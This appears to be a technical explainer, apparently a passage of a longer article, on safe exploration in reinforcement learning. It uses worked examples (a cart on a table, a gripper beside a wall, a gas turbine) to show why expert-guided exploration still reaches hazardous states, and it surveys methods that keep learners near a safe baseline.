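# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: why expert guidance still leaves hazards within reach, and how exploration can be constrained

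## How a robot learns by trial, and what it means to explore safely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for their results. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying the learner's goal and leaving open how to reach it. A bad action in a video game loses a few points, but a robot that tries the wrong action can wreck itself or injure someone nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot try unfamiliar actions without causing such harm.

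*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early statement of the problem, lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

### A cart on a table

A simpler example is a motorised cart on a two-metre table with no rail. The cart starts at rest at the left-hand end and must stop as soon as it can at a mark 20 centimetres short of the right-hand edge. Ten times a second, the controller reads the cart's *state*, which is its speed and its distance from that edge, and picks one of three *actions*: push forward, coast or brake. Each step has a *reward*, a number that scores it. A step that leaves the cart on the table scores −1, and one that takes it over the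 edge scores −100 and ends the run. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. The states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose γ is 1 and the motor can speed the cart up or slow it down by 2 metres per second every second. In the fastest successful run, the cart speeds up for half the distance and brakes for the other half. This takes about 1.9 seconds, or 19 steps, and gives a return of −19. A cart that never brakes goes over the edge in its fifteenth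 step and ends with −114.

Any state off the table is a *hazardous state*, one the robot must not enter. The cart has passed a *point of no return* when it is still on the table but can no longer avoid falling off. For example, the cart needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second, so it will fall if it is heading towards the edge at that speed and is 20 centimetres away.

Many algorithms work by estimating a *Q-value* for each pair of state and action: the expected return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, studied the classic method, which keeps the estimates in a table and corrects one entry after each step:

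Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum is taken over all actions b available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and the table holds −8 for all three actions when the cart is 5 centimetres from the edge and moving at 1 metre per second. The controller pushes forward, the cart falls, and the entry for pushing drops to 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−100) = −54. The entries for coasting and braking stay at −8, although either action would also have sent the cart over the edge. Because the update uses the best entry of the next state, the estimates for earlier states, where braking could still have helped, don't reflect the danger until the cart has fallen from this state after trying each of the three actions.

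### Trying actions that look worse

A controller exploits what it knows when it takes the action with the highest estimate. Exploration, in the words of Amodei and colleagues, means "taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information" in order to learn from them. A learner that only exploits tends to get stuck on an inferior action. One standard test uses 2,000 simulated problems, each a repeated choice among ten options with noisy rewards. Such a learner found the best option in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first tries of the best option gave low rewards, and it never tried that option again.

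When there are only a few actions, the usual way to make the controller explore is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability 1 − ε the controller takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including that one. For the cart, with three actions and ε = 0.1, the best-looking action has a probability of about 0.933 and each of the others about 0.033.

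Real motors accept any force within a range, so there is no list to draw from. *Fade to... Red?* (2026), a paper on exploration noise for robots, describes the simplest and most widely used alternative, which is to perturb the action:

a = π(s) + noise, with noise drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

where π(s) is the action that the policy proposes. The popular algorithms DDPG and TD3 add either this Gaussian noise or Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, whose successive values resemble one another, while a third algorithm, SAC, samples its actions from a Gaussian whose shape depends on the state. If the cart's policy asks for a gentle push of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and σ is 0.3, about one draw in 44 turns it into a push above 0.8. Designers commonly shrink ε or σ as training goes on.

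Neither rule accounts for where the edge is. Amodei and colleagues made this point about epsilon-greedy and about R-max, a method that treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. They also warned that, counterintuitively, cleverer exploration could be worse. The next step often undoes a single stray push, but a learner that commits to a bad plan for two seconds, say to find out how the cart behaves at full speed, has no such chance to recover.

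One reason not to set ε to zero is theoretical. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning reaches the correct values with probability 1, given bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The most important condition, they say, is that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. They grant that this may seem strong, but argue that under the theorem's assumptions no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. Read literally, the condition requires the cart to push forward infinitely many times when it is 5 centimetres from the edge.

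A useful cart does not necessarily have to fall. Real training runs are finite, and the controllers that robots learn by reinforcement today are mostly neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. More importantly, the theorem describes a learner that starts with no knowledge of how the world responds to its actions. An engineer who tells the controller where the table ends changes the problem, and much of the research on safe exploration consists of ways to supply such knowledge.

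### Borrowing from an expert

The most natural source of knowledge about a task is a person or controller that can already do it. A *demonstration* is a recording of the states they encounter and the action they take in each. *Imitation learning* trains a policy on demonstrations to reproduce the recorded action in each state. The trained policy, the person, or the original controller can serve as an *expert policy*.

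An expert policy can guide trial and error without replacing it. In *biased exploration*, the learner still tries actions that don't currently look best, but it favors those the expert would take. The cart might still explore on one step in ten, but copy a skilled operator on half of those steps and choose uniformly at random on the other half. The unguided share of steps is the *random component*, which for the cart falls from 10% of all steps to 5%.

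García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue for steering exploration because random exploration wastes a great deal of time in irrelevant parts of the state space and can lead to damage or injury. In the methods they describe, the learner starts with knowledge from a teacher, derives a policy from a fixed set of demonstrations, or receives a teacher's advice during training. For example, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began its search from a population that included neural networks copied from error-free teacher policies. Many of these methods originally had other purposes, such as faster learning, and turned out to suit dangerous tasks. Their protection can be temporary, because some learners start from a teacher's examples but then go back to choosing actions by their own estimates,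 with some randomness.

### What counts as safe

The helicopter competition scored performance after learning, so its scores don't show how many crashes happened during training. A learner can end up with a safe policy after unsafe training, as a well-known simulated task shows. The learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, receiving −1 per move and −100 per fall. It follows an epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, which means it picks a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the best route, which runs along the cliff edge and never ends in a fall if followed exactly. But the learner keeps falling during training because its random actions sometimes take it over the edge.

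García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning broadly, covering safety in "the learning and/or deployment processes". For robots, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, call for safety in both, because failures during learning are expensive in hardware. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard algorithms guarantee neither. One way to address this is to train in a simulator, where accidents do no physical damage. Mestres and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training on the hardware. This approach works well when the simulator is good enough, but Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many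 complex situations.

"Safe" can also mean more or less. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels, and the weakest merely encourages safety. A penalty such as the cart's −100 belongs here, and so does a limit on *expected cost*:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … ] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is a budget fixed in advance. (A decision problem with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process.) Suppose the cart's owner draws a line 10 centimetres from the edge, charges a cost of 1 for every step the cart spends beyond it, and allows one such step per run on average.

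A stronger requirement limits the *probability of a violation*, meaning an entry into a hazardous state or a breach of a stated limit such as the owner's line. Mestres and colleagues write it for a whole run:

P(the state stays in the allowed region at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ the tolerated risk. They stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, and the cart shows why. One cart crosses the line for a single step in every run. Another crosses it in one run out of twenty and stays beyond it for twenty steps. Both average one step per run and both meet the budget, yet the first breaches the limit in 100% of its runs and the second in 5%. A small enough budget does give a probability limit. Every run with a breach costs at least 1, so an average cost of 0.05 means that at most 5% of runs contain one. It also matters whether the probability applies to a run or to a step,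 as in the version that Brunke and colleagues give: 99% per step over 19 steps comes to only about 83% per run if the steps are independent.

The strongest requirement is *no violation* at any step, and a guarantee of this always rests on assumptions. A rule that brakes the cart early enough will keep it on the table forever, provided the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. If dust on the table halves this deceleration, the stopping distance at 1 metre per second grows from 25 to 50 centimetres.

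How strict a safety constraint should be depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision between cars. It accepts soft constraints in simulation or where the system can recover, such as after going slightly too fast. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most research in the field treated safety as a soft constraint. The advantage is that nobody has to supply a model of the robot or its surroundings, because the learner picks up the safety aspects through experience. But the learner is then free to explore every state and action, including dangerous ones, which makes this approach a poor choice for a cart that will not survive its first fall.

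There are five main views on how to constrain a robot's exploration when expert guidance still leaves hazards within reach. The first is to keep the learner close to the expert, so that it rarely meets a situation the expert would have avoided. The second is to limit how much harm the learner may cause and have it maximise reward within that limit. The third is to put a filter between the learner and the motors that replaces unsafe actions before they happen. The fourth is to confine the robot to states certified as safe from data, and to enlarge that region as more evidence comes in. The fifth is to rely on a person who watches, steps in or answers when asked. Amodei and colleagues had sketched versions of most of these by 2016. Supporters of the different views disagree about whether a robot has to experience danger to learn to avoid it, what happens when the knowledge of danger is wrong,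 and how much learning and performance to give up for safety.

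## Why guided exploration can still reach hazardous states

Guided exploration methods usually keep some unguided trials so that the learner can find better actions than its guide suggests. Any of these trials can end in a hazardous state, and even one that does no damage can take the learner to a state where the guidance no longer helps.

### Guidance from an expert and guidance from the task

A robot arm with seven joints has one more joint than it needs to place its hand in any position and orientation, so it can usually reach the same pose in infinitely many ways. Dividing each joint's range into only ten positions gives ten million combinations, before counting speeds. Ramirez and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations with application to redundant robot control*, noted that it is hard for a person to demonstrate everything in a space this large. They proposed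 biased exploration, which uses the demonstrations to help the learner avoid unnecessary states and actions. They analysed the method's convergence and tested it on a seven-joint arm, where it sped up learning and produced a policy that completed the task.

In their survey *Model-free reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations*, Ramírez, Yu and Perrusquía (2021) wrote that standard learners explore excessively and so reach dangerous states and actions. Demonstrations reduce this excess, but methods that use them still need some exploration and improve safety only indirectly. One rule in the survey, which Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2011, condenses the demonstrations into a simple policy. The learner follows that policy with one fixed probability, acts at random with another, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Roboticists still work on combining demonstrations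 with exploration, as in *Solving robotics tasks with prior demonstration via exploration-efficient deep reinforcement learning* (2026).

Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, give exact probabilities for a similar mixture, the (ε, δ)-greedy rule. Its bias comes from the description of the task, not from an expert. With probability 1 − ε the controller takes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value. The rest is exploration, and it has two parts: ε = δb + δe. With probability δb the controller takes a *biased action*, which should bring the robot closer to completing the task, and with probability δe it picks uniformly from all A available actions. If the greedy and biased actions differ, the probabilities are:

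- greedy action: 1 − ε + δe/A
- biased action: δb + δe/A
- each other action: δe/A

For the cart, with three actions and δb = δe = 0.05, these probabilities are about 0.917, 0.067 and 0.017. The last is half the probability under plain epsilon-greedy.

To compute the biased action, the designer first writes the task in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach an exit" or "always avoid the obstacles". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a chart of the task's stages that shows which places the robot should reach next. The learner counts how often each action has led from one place to another and uses the counts to estimate which moves are possible and how likely each is to succeed. Among the paths with the fewest moves, it picks the one whose moves are most likely to all succeed. The biased action is the one most likely to complete the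 first move on that path.

This guidance favors short routes over reliable ones. In one example, a robot in a corridor is two moves from one exit and four from the other. The short route works with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the long one always works, yet the biased action moves the robot toward the nearer exit. Kantaros and Wang acknowledge that this is not the best way to complete the task. It does no harm in a corridor, but beside a stairwell a move that goes wrong three times in ten would be dangerous. Early in training the learner may have no map, and when it cannot find a path it picks the biased action at random too, so the random component can be as large as ε until the map fills in.

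In *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) adapted the rule to neural networks and a simulated wheeled robot with 23 actions. Before training, they simulated each action 20 times from many starting points and recorded how often the robot stayed out of forbidden areas. For the biased actions in their training examples, they used only actions whose success rate was within 0.1 of the safest action's. If the safest action avoids forbidden areas 60% of the time, one that avoids them 50% of the time still qualifies. The robot picks its random action from all 23 without this check.

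In their more cluttered environments, with 10 to 12 obstacles, the trained controller succeeded in 72.5% of runs in the layouts it had trained on and 63% in new ones, while three standard algorithms almost never succeeded. These rates are for the controller after training. During training, the learner received a penalty when it collided, the episode ended, and the next one began with an undamaged robot.

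### How a small random component adds up

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) state in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that epsilon-greedy exploration is unsafe because its random component always has some chance of picking a damaging action.

Picture a gripper sliding along a wall. It has four moves: forward, back, away from the wall and into it. One of the four is hazardous, so the hazardous share of actions, h, is 1/4. Call a step *exposed* if at least one hazardous action is available, as it is here throughout. To be generous to the method, assume that the greedy and biased actions are always safe. A violation then happens only when the controller draws at random and the draw is a bad one, which has probability

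p = δe · h

at each exposed step. The gripper avoids a violation at one step with probability 1 − p and at T steps in a row with probability (1 − p)^T, so

P(at least one violation in T exposed steps) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

With δe = 0.05, p is 0.0125, or one violation in 80 exposed steps on average. Over 100 exposed steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 72%. The table gives the result for other values of δe.

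| Random component δe | Chance of a violation in 100 exposed steps | In 1,000 exposed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 12% | 71% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2% | 12% |

If the gripper explores on one step in ten, the first row gives the risk when none of its exploration is guided, and the second when half is. Guidance lowers the probability of hitting the wall from 92% to 72%, which still isn't safe. Keeping the risk at 1% over 100 exposed steps would take a δe of about 0.0004, or one random action in 2,500 steps. A learner that explores so rarely will take a very long time to find anything the expert missed.

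Guidance can also reduce T, the number of exposed steps, if the expert stays well away from hazards, but that depends on the task. An expert wiping a wall has to keep the gripper next to it. In the cliff task, the fastest route runs along the edge, so a learner guided by the fastest demonstration would be exposed at nearly every move.

Gaussian noise causes the same problem in robots with continuous actions. Suppose the policy always keeps its command three standard deviations of the noise below the force that would cause damage, and only excess force is dangerous. A normal draw exceeds that margin with probability 0.00135. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of at least one excess is about 74%, and a controller that acts ten times a second makes that many draws in 100 seconds. A margin of four standard deviations reduces the chance to about 3%, but over an hour at the same rate it rises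 to 68%. If successive draws are similar, as in Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, there are fewer separate episodes of excessive force, but each tends to last longer.

### Why the random component is hard to remove

Setting δe to zero would remove this source of risk, but it would also undermine the usual argument that the learner finds the best policy. That argument requires the learner to try every action infinitely often, including the hazardous ones. Kantaros and Wang keep this condition, which comes from Watkins and Dayan, while shrinking ε towards zero.

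No schedule for shrinking δe can satisfy both demands if the learner relies on random draws to meet the convergence condition. Suppose the learner returns to the same exposed state again and again and uses a random component of δ(n) on its nth visit. Its chance of never having a violation is the product of all the terms 1 − h·δ(n). If no term is zero, this product is positive when the sum of the δ(n) is finite and zero when the sum is infinite. The learner needs an infinite sum to draw at random infinitely often, so a violation is eventually certain.

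Two schedules with h = 1/4 show the choice. If δ(n) is 1/n, the chance of a violation is 74% after 100 visits and 92% after 10,000, and it keeps rising towards 100%. If δ(n) is 1/n², the chance never goes above 36%, but the learner makes fewer than two random draws on average, however long it runs. It can't have tried all four moves through random draws, let alone tried them repeatedly.

A robot cannot meet the convergence condition if a violation destroys it. The algorithm of Kantaros and Wang ends an episode after a collision and starts another from a randomly selected place, which a simulator can do millions of times. A real arm wrecked by an exploratory action can't continue learning or use what it learned about the hazard. Removing the hazardous actions beforehand resolves the conflict, because the proof then needs only the remaining actions, but someone has to know which actions are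 hazardous in which states.

### Leaving the region the expert covered

A random action changes the robot's state, so it can take the robot off course for more than one step. The calculation so far leaves this out because it treats the risk of each random action separately. Once off course, the robot may reach states that the demonstrations don't cover, since they include only the states that the expert visited. For example, if an operator always brakes in good time, the recordings contain no examples of a fast cart close to the edge.

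What happens next depends on the form of the guidance. Ramírez and colleagues describe one method that gives the learner a bonus for staying near demonstrated states and actions. The bonus follows a bell curve, so at three standard deviations from the nearest recording it has fallen to about 1% of its peak, and the learner is practically unguided. An imitation network produces an action for any state, even one unlike its training data. If the action is wrong, the robot moves further from the data, where the next action is even less reliable.

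Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an imitating policy makes a mistake with probability e in the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1. Over T steps the imitator's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

e · T²

If a policy makes mistakes at a rate of e per step, its excess cost over T steps can reach about e · T². This is because the first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case the policy never recovers and incurs the full cost at every remaining step. If it recovered immediately each time, the excess would be only about e · T. With one mistake per 1,000 steps and a run of 100 steps, the excess is about 10 in the worst case and 0.1 with immediate recovery.

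Random exploration adds more mistakes. With three actions and δe = 0.05, random draws alone take the learner away from the expert's choice on about 3.3% of steps. Over 100 steps, the worst-case formula then gives a loss of 333, but the loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The worst case need not happen, since a slow cart in the middle of the table can correct a stray push at the next step. A person or a complete controller can also respond sensibly to a state that no recording contains, so compounding error is mainly a problem for guidance learned from recordings. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Human Experts*, Ramirez and Yu later added a threshold on the learner's uncertainty about a state and action.

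### Passing the point of no return

Sometimes the right advice comes too late. A vehicle moving at speed v with a braking deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1 metre. If less than a metre of table is left, even an expert cannot stop it before it goes over the edge.

Hans and colleagues define terms for such cases. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a chosen threshold, as the cart's −100 for a fall does. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is *critical* if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*. The cart's motion involves no chance, so its supercritical states are its points of no return. When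 chance plays a part, the term also covers states where disaster is merely possible under every policy.

The cart passes through all these stages in less than two seconds if it pushes forward at every step from the start:

| Pushes so far | Speed | Distance to the edge | Distance needed to stop | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 m/s | 1.19 m | 0.81 m | safe |
| 10 | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | critical |
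| 11 | 2.2 m/s | 0.79 m | 1.21 m | supercritical |

After ten pushes, braking immediately will stop the cart exactly at the edge, but pushing or coasting for one more step makes the fall unavoidable. Two of the three actions are therefore fatal, so h is 2/3, and with δe = 0.05 the random component chooses one of them on one visit in 30. If the cart pushes an eleventh time and an expert then takes over and brakes as hard as possible, it still goes over the edge in the fifth step of braking, at about 1.3 metres per second.

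If the operator starts braking earlier, after nine pushes, it takes at least two stray actions to make a fall unavoidable. That is much less likely in any one run, but training involves thousands of runs. Counting only the actions that cause an immediate fall would miss most of the danger. After eleven pushes, no single action makes the cart fall at the next step, so h would be zero by that count even though a fall is already unavoidable.

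The agent cannot detect the danger from the reward either. Each step on the table scores −1, whether the cart is safe or doomed. In the simulated gas turbine that Hans and colleagues built as a test, a reward below −1 counts as fatal, but the reward rises as the turbine passes the point of no return. At each step, the controller can keep the fuel level, which ranges from 0 to 1, or change it by 0.05. More fuel means more power and more reward, but above a fuel level of 0.5 a damaging vibration, the "humming", multiplies from step to step.

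In their equations, a controller can start from a quiet turbine at 0.5 and raise the fuel at every step. At 0.85 the reward is about 2.9, and the controller can still retreat by cutting the fuel at every step, with the reward never falling below about −0.2. One more increase, to 0.9, raises the reward to 3.1 but leaves the turbine supercritical. Even if the controller immediately starts cutting the fuel, the next four rewards are about 2.6, 1.7, 0.3 and −2.0. The last of these is fatal, and no choice after the increase to 0.9 could have prevented it.

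Hans and colleagues found a way to explore this turbine safely. Their learner estimates the lowest reward that would follow from an action, tries the action only if that estimate is acceptable, and has a backup policy to return the turbine to familiar states. It explores outward from the starting state instead of choosing actions at random. In one experiment the backup was an existing cautious controller, and in another the learner derived it from a teacher's trajectory of 324 transitions. Neither experiment had a fatal transition, and both produced data good enough to learn optimal or near-optimal policies. The second explored less of the state space because the short demonstration produced a poorer backup policy, and the learner rejected some actions sooner than necessary. Both experiments were simulations with two state variables, and the researchers left high-dimensional problems to future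 work.

### Overrating what the learner has not tried

The gripper calculation assumed that the greedy action is safe. This assumption has little support early in training, because the learner has no evidence about actions it hasn't tried.

Q-learning's starting values can be arbitrary, and designers often choose zero. All the cart's rewards are negative, so a starting value of zero is better than anything it can achieve. The cart might reach the critical state after ten pushes, having braked there before and lowered its estimate for braking to −8. Its estimates for pushing and coasting would still be zero, so the greedy choice would be one of these two fatal actions. With δb = δe = 0.05, the controller takes its greedy action with a probability of about 0.917, which is 55 times the probability of an action that only the random component can select. The cart would probably fall even if δe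 were zero.

A neural network estimates the value of an untried action by extrapolating from other actions. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low, and the greedy rule tends to select the ones that are too high. If a robot has 23 equally good actions and the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. Kantaros and Wang mention a related weakness in rival methods that use learned values to guide exploration, since those values can be inaccurate in early episodes.

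Demonstrations can counteract some of this overestimation. Ramírez and colleagues describe methods that lower the values of actions the expert did not take. One of them, DQfD, trains the network until the demonstrated action's value exceeds that of every alternative by a set margin. They note that the demonstrated action may then keep the highest value permanently, which would prevent the learner from ever improving on the expert. The margin also applies only in states that have a demonstration. Stray actions lead to states that have none, where nothing corrects an overestimated value until the learner acts on it.

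### When the guidance fades

Designers often reduce the guidance as training proceeds because they want a learner that can act without its guide or outperform it. Wang and colleagues start with δb = δe = 0.5, so every action is exploratory at first and half of them are random. A robot with h = 1/4 at every step would then commit a violation every eight steps on average. Both shares decline linearly with the number of episodes, but δb declines 1.25 times as fast. After 200,000 episodes, they set δb to zero.

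Random actions therefore become rarer overall but make up a growing share of exploration. When δe has fallen to 0.3, δb has fallen to 0.25, and 55% of exploratory actions are random. If the linear decline brings δb to zero when δe reaches 0.1, all exploration from then on is random. The gripper would still have a 92% chance of hitting the wall within 100 exposed steps.

The danger once guidance fades depends on what the learner already knows by then. If it had many accidents early on, its Q-values for the worst actions may already be low enough that it avoids them. But if the guidance worked well, it has had few accidents, and its estimates for hazardous actions may still be close to their starting values. For example, if a careful operator steers a cart through its first thousand runs, it may never have moved fast near the edge, and it has to learn about that combination after the operator's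 influence has gone.

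## The view that the learner should stay close to the expert

If the expert's actions are safe and the unguided ones are not, the obvious remedy is to limit the unguided actions, or to allow them only in situations the expert has covered. The expert's record marks out a region the robot has already visited without harm, and the learner stays in or near that region while it improves. This approach needs no map of the hazards and no model of how the robot moves.

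Reducing noise can make violations much rarer, which supports this view. With the earlier margin of three standard deviations, a controller that acts ten times a second would exceed the damaging force about 49 times an hour. Halving the noise makes the margin six standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding that force even once in the hour falls to about 1 in 28,000. Halving the share of uniform random actions, by contrast, only halves the rate of violations. A learner that makes small changes to an expert's actions can therefore be far safer than one that occasionally takes an unrelated action, provided the expert's own actions leave a margin.

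### Small noise around a baseline

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called PI-SRL. It starts from a *baseline behaviour*, an expert policy that performs the task safely but far from optimally. In their experiments, the baseline was an automatic controller.

The learner first copies the baseline. It keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state and the action that goes with it, and compares every new state with the nearest stored one. If a state is a list of n numbers, the distance between the new state s and a stored state c is

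d(s, c) = √[(s₁ − c₁)² + (s₂ − c₂)² + … + (sₙ − cₙ)²]

A state is *known* if it is within a threshold θ of a stored state, and *unknown* otherwise. The risk function is 0 for known states and 1 for unknown ones. The learner repeats the stored action in a known state. In an unknown state, the baseline picks the action, and the learner stores the state and action as a new case.

García and Fernández recorded 100 simulated helicopter flights, which gave them 600,000 cases, but a policy that copied the nearest case still crashed continuously. Small copying errors carried it into states that no recording covered, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. The version that consulted the baseline in unfamiliar states needed fewer than 50,000 cases and flew without crashing.

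Once the copy is good enough, the learner tries to improve on it:

1. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the robot is back in a known one.
3. After each run, the learner discards the experience unless the total reward came close to the best so far (within 5%). From a good run it adds the unknown states to its memory, and it replaces a stored action if the noisy version turned out better than expected.

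García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. They advise starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is accurate or the damage becomes too great.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, the baseline parked a car by driving the long way round an obstacle, for an average reward of 4.75 per trial. With σ at 0.0009, the learner had no collisions but barely improved. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and averaged about 6.1, but it collided in about 79 of 500 trials. Raising σ a further tenfold brought more collisions and less reward.

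The helicopter task, from the 2009 competition, was harder. It had 12 state variables and four controls, and the helicopter had to hover in wind. Drifting more than 20 metres from the target was one way to crash. The rewards for the three learners below are averages over 5,000 training episodes.

| Policy | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the baseline, no exploration | −85,130 | none |
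| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | a low number |
| Evolutionary method that won the competition | −14,260 | significantly more |

Staying close to the baseline removed more than half of the penalty without any crashes. Getting near the best known performance took ten times as much noise and led to some crashes. A business simulation showed the same pattern, with bankruptcies instead of crashes. Low and medium noise caused no bankruptcies, while the highest profits came with a few.

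The danger of exploration also depends on where the better policies lie. A learner that balances a pole on a cart gets more reward by keeping the pole upright and the cart central, so its known states moved away from failure as it improved. In the noisiest useful setting, 126 of its 243 failures came in the first third of training. The parking learner's known states moved towards failure, because the shorter routes passed closer to the obstacle. García and Fernández concluded that the method cannot avoid all failures where the edge of the known region is also the edge of the hazardous one, and they called only the copying stage "completely safe".

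The cart shows how the distance test can fail. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states while the baseline runs. Suppose an expert makes the fastest successful run, with nine pushes, one step of coasting and nine of braking. For that run, θ is about 0.22, with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. If the learner pushes a tenth time instead of coasting, it enters the critical state, at 2 metres per second with 1 metre of table left. At the same point in the recording, the expert was moving at 1.8 metres per second with 1.01 metres left. The two states are 0.20 apart, which is less than θ, so the learner treats the critical state as known and keeps adding noise. If the noise weakens the braking at all, the cart falls. García and Fernández suggested, as future work, a mechanism to detect when a known state can lead directly to a hazardous one.

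Two further experiments tested the baseline. The researchers had trained the parking copy with a little random disturbance in the steering. When they tripled the disturbance and switched off exploration, the same policy kept hitting the wall. They also started the helicopter learner from worse policies. It still learned to hover almost optimally when its starting policy crashed occasionally, though it crashed more along the way. When it started from a policy that crashed in nearly every episode, it improved somewhat and then stopped improving.

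### Exploring only where the learner is confident

Distance between images is a poor measure of similarity for a robot that sees through a camera, because two images of the same situation can differ in thousands of pixels. Ramirez and Yu used the learner's uncertainty instead in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Human Experts*.

Their method relies on *dropout*, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In *Monte Carlo dropout* it stays on, and the network evaluates the same state and action several times with different units missing. If K passes give the estimates Q₁ to Q_K, the learner can use their mean as its estimate and their standard deviation as its *model uncertainty*:

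mean = (Q₁ + … + Q_K) / K

u = √[((Q₁ − mean)² + … + (Q_K − mean)²) / K]

The passes tend to agree where the network has had plenty of training data and to scatter where it has had little. Suppose five passes for braking in a familiar state give −8, −9, −8, −7 and −8. Their mean is −8 and u is about 0.6. For a hard push that the learner has rarely tried, they give −3, −20, −9, −14 and −4, with a mean of −10 and a u of about 6.4. The learner may explore only where u is below a set threshold. If the threshold is 1, it may try variations on the braking but not the push, whereas a threshold of 10 allows both.

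Ramirez and Yu found that a lower threshold made the policy safer, while a higher one could make learning converge faster. This is expected because a low threshold admits only state-action pairs that the learner already knows something about, so the learner's knowledge grows slowly outward from the expert's data. The threshold, u, is awkward to choose because it has the same units as the return. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves u unchanged, a lenient threshold becomes strict.

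In their test on a two-joint arm moving in a plane, the method earned more reward during training than biased exploration and reached an optimal policy within its safety constraints. A closely related paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Human Demonstrations*, reports a similar result on the same kind of arm. However, the test is small. With ten positions per joint, the arm has 100 combinations, which an expert could demonstrate in an afternoon, while the seven-joint arm in Ramirez and Yu's earlier work has ten million.

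Uncertainty also differs from danger. A gentle push in the middle of the table may be new to the cart but harmless. A robot that has walked along a cliff edge many times has little uncertainty there, although one stray step would send it over. *DEFENDER* (Correia and Alexandre, 2023) adds information about danger by giving the learner a small set of unsafe demonstrations as well as safe ones. At every step, the method compares the current trajectory with both sets and filters it out if it resembles the unsafe ones. Someone has to record the unsafe demonstrations first, which is much more expensive for a helicopter than for a cart in a simulator.

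### Training the guide where accidents are allowed

Recorded demonstrations limit all of these methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) points out that the most successful approaches learn a safe set from existing data, and that the available demonstrations often constrain what these approaches can do. An engineer can avoid this limit by training an expert instead of recording one.

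Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train a policy called the *safe guide* in a laboratory or simulator, where unsafe actions are acceptable. The guide has no task, because its designers may not yet know what the robot will have to do. It receives a cost for unsafe interactions and learns to keep the expected cost of an episode within a set limit. Within that limit, it earns an artificial reward for the distance between each state and the next. Without this reward, a guide that only varied its actions as much as possible might explore very little, because random pushes tend to cancel out.

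The guide then moves to the real task. Yang and colleagues prove that it stays within the budget there under three conditions. The robot must have the same actions in both places, the laboratory budget must be no looser than the real one, and the guide's simplified description of the state must preserve everything that affects future cost. Then

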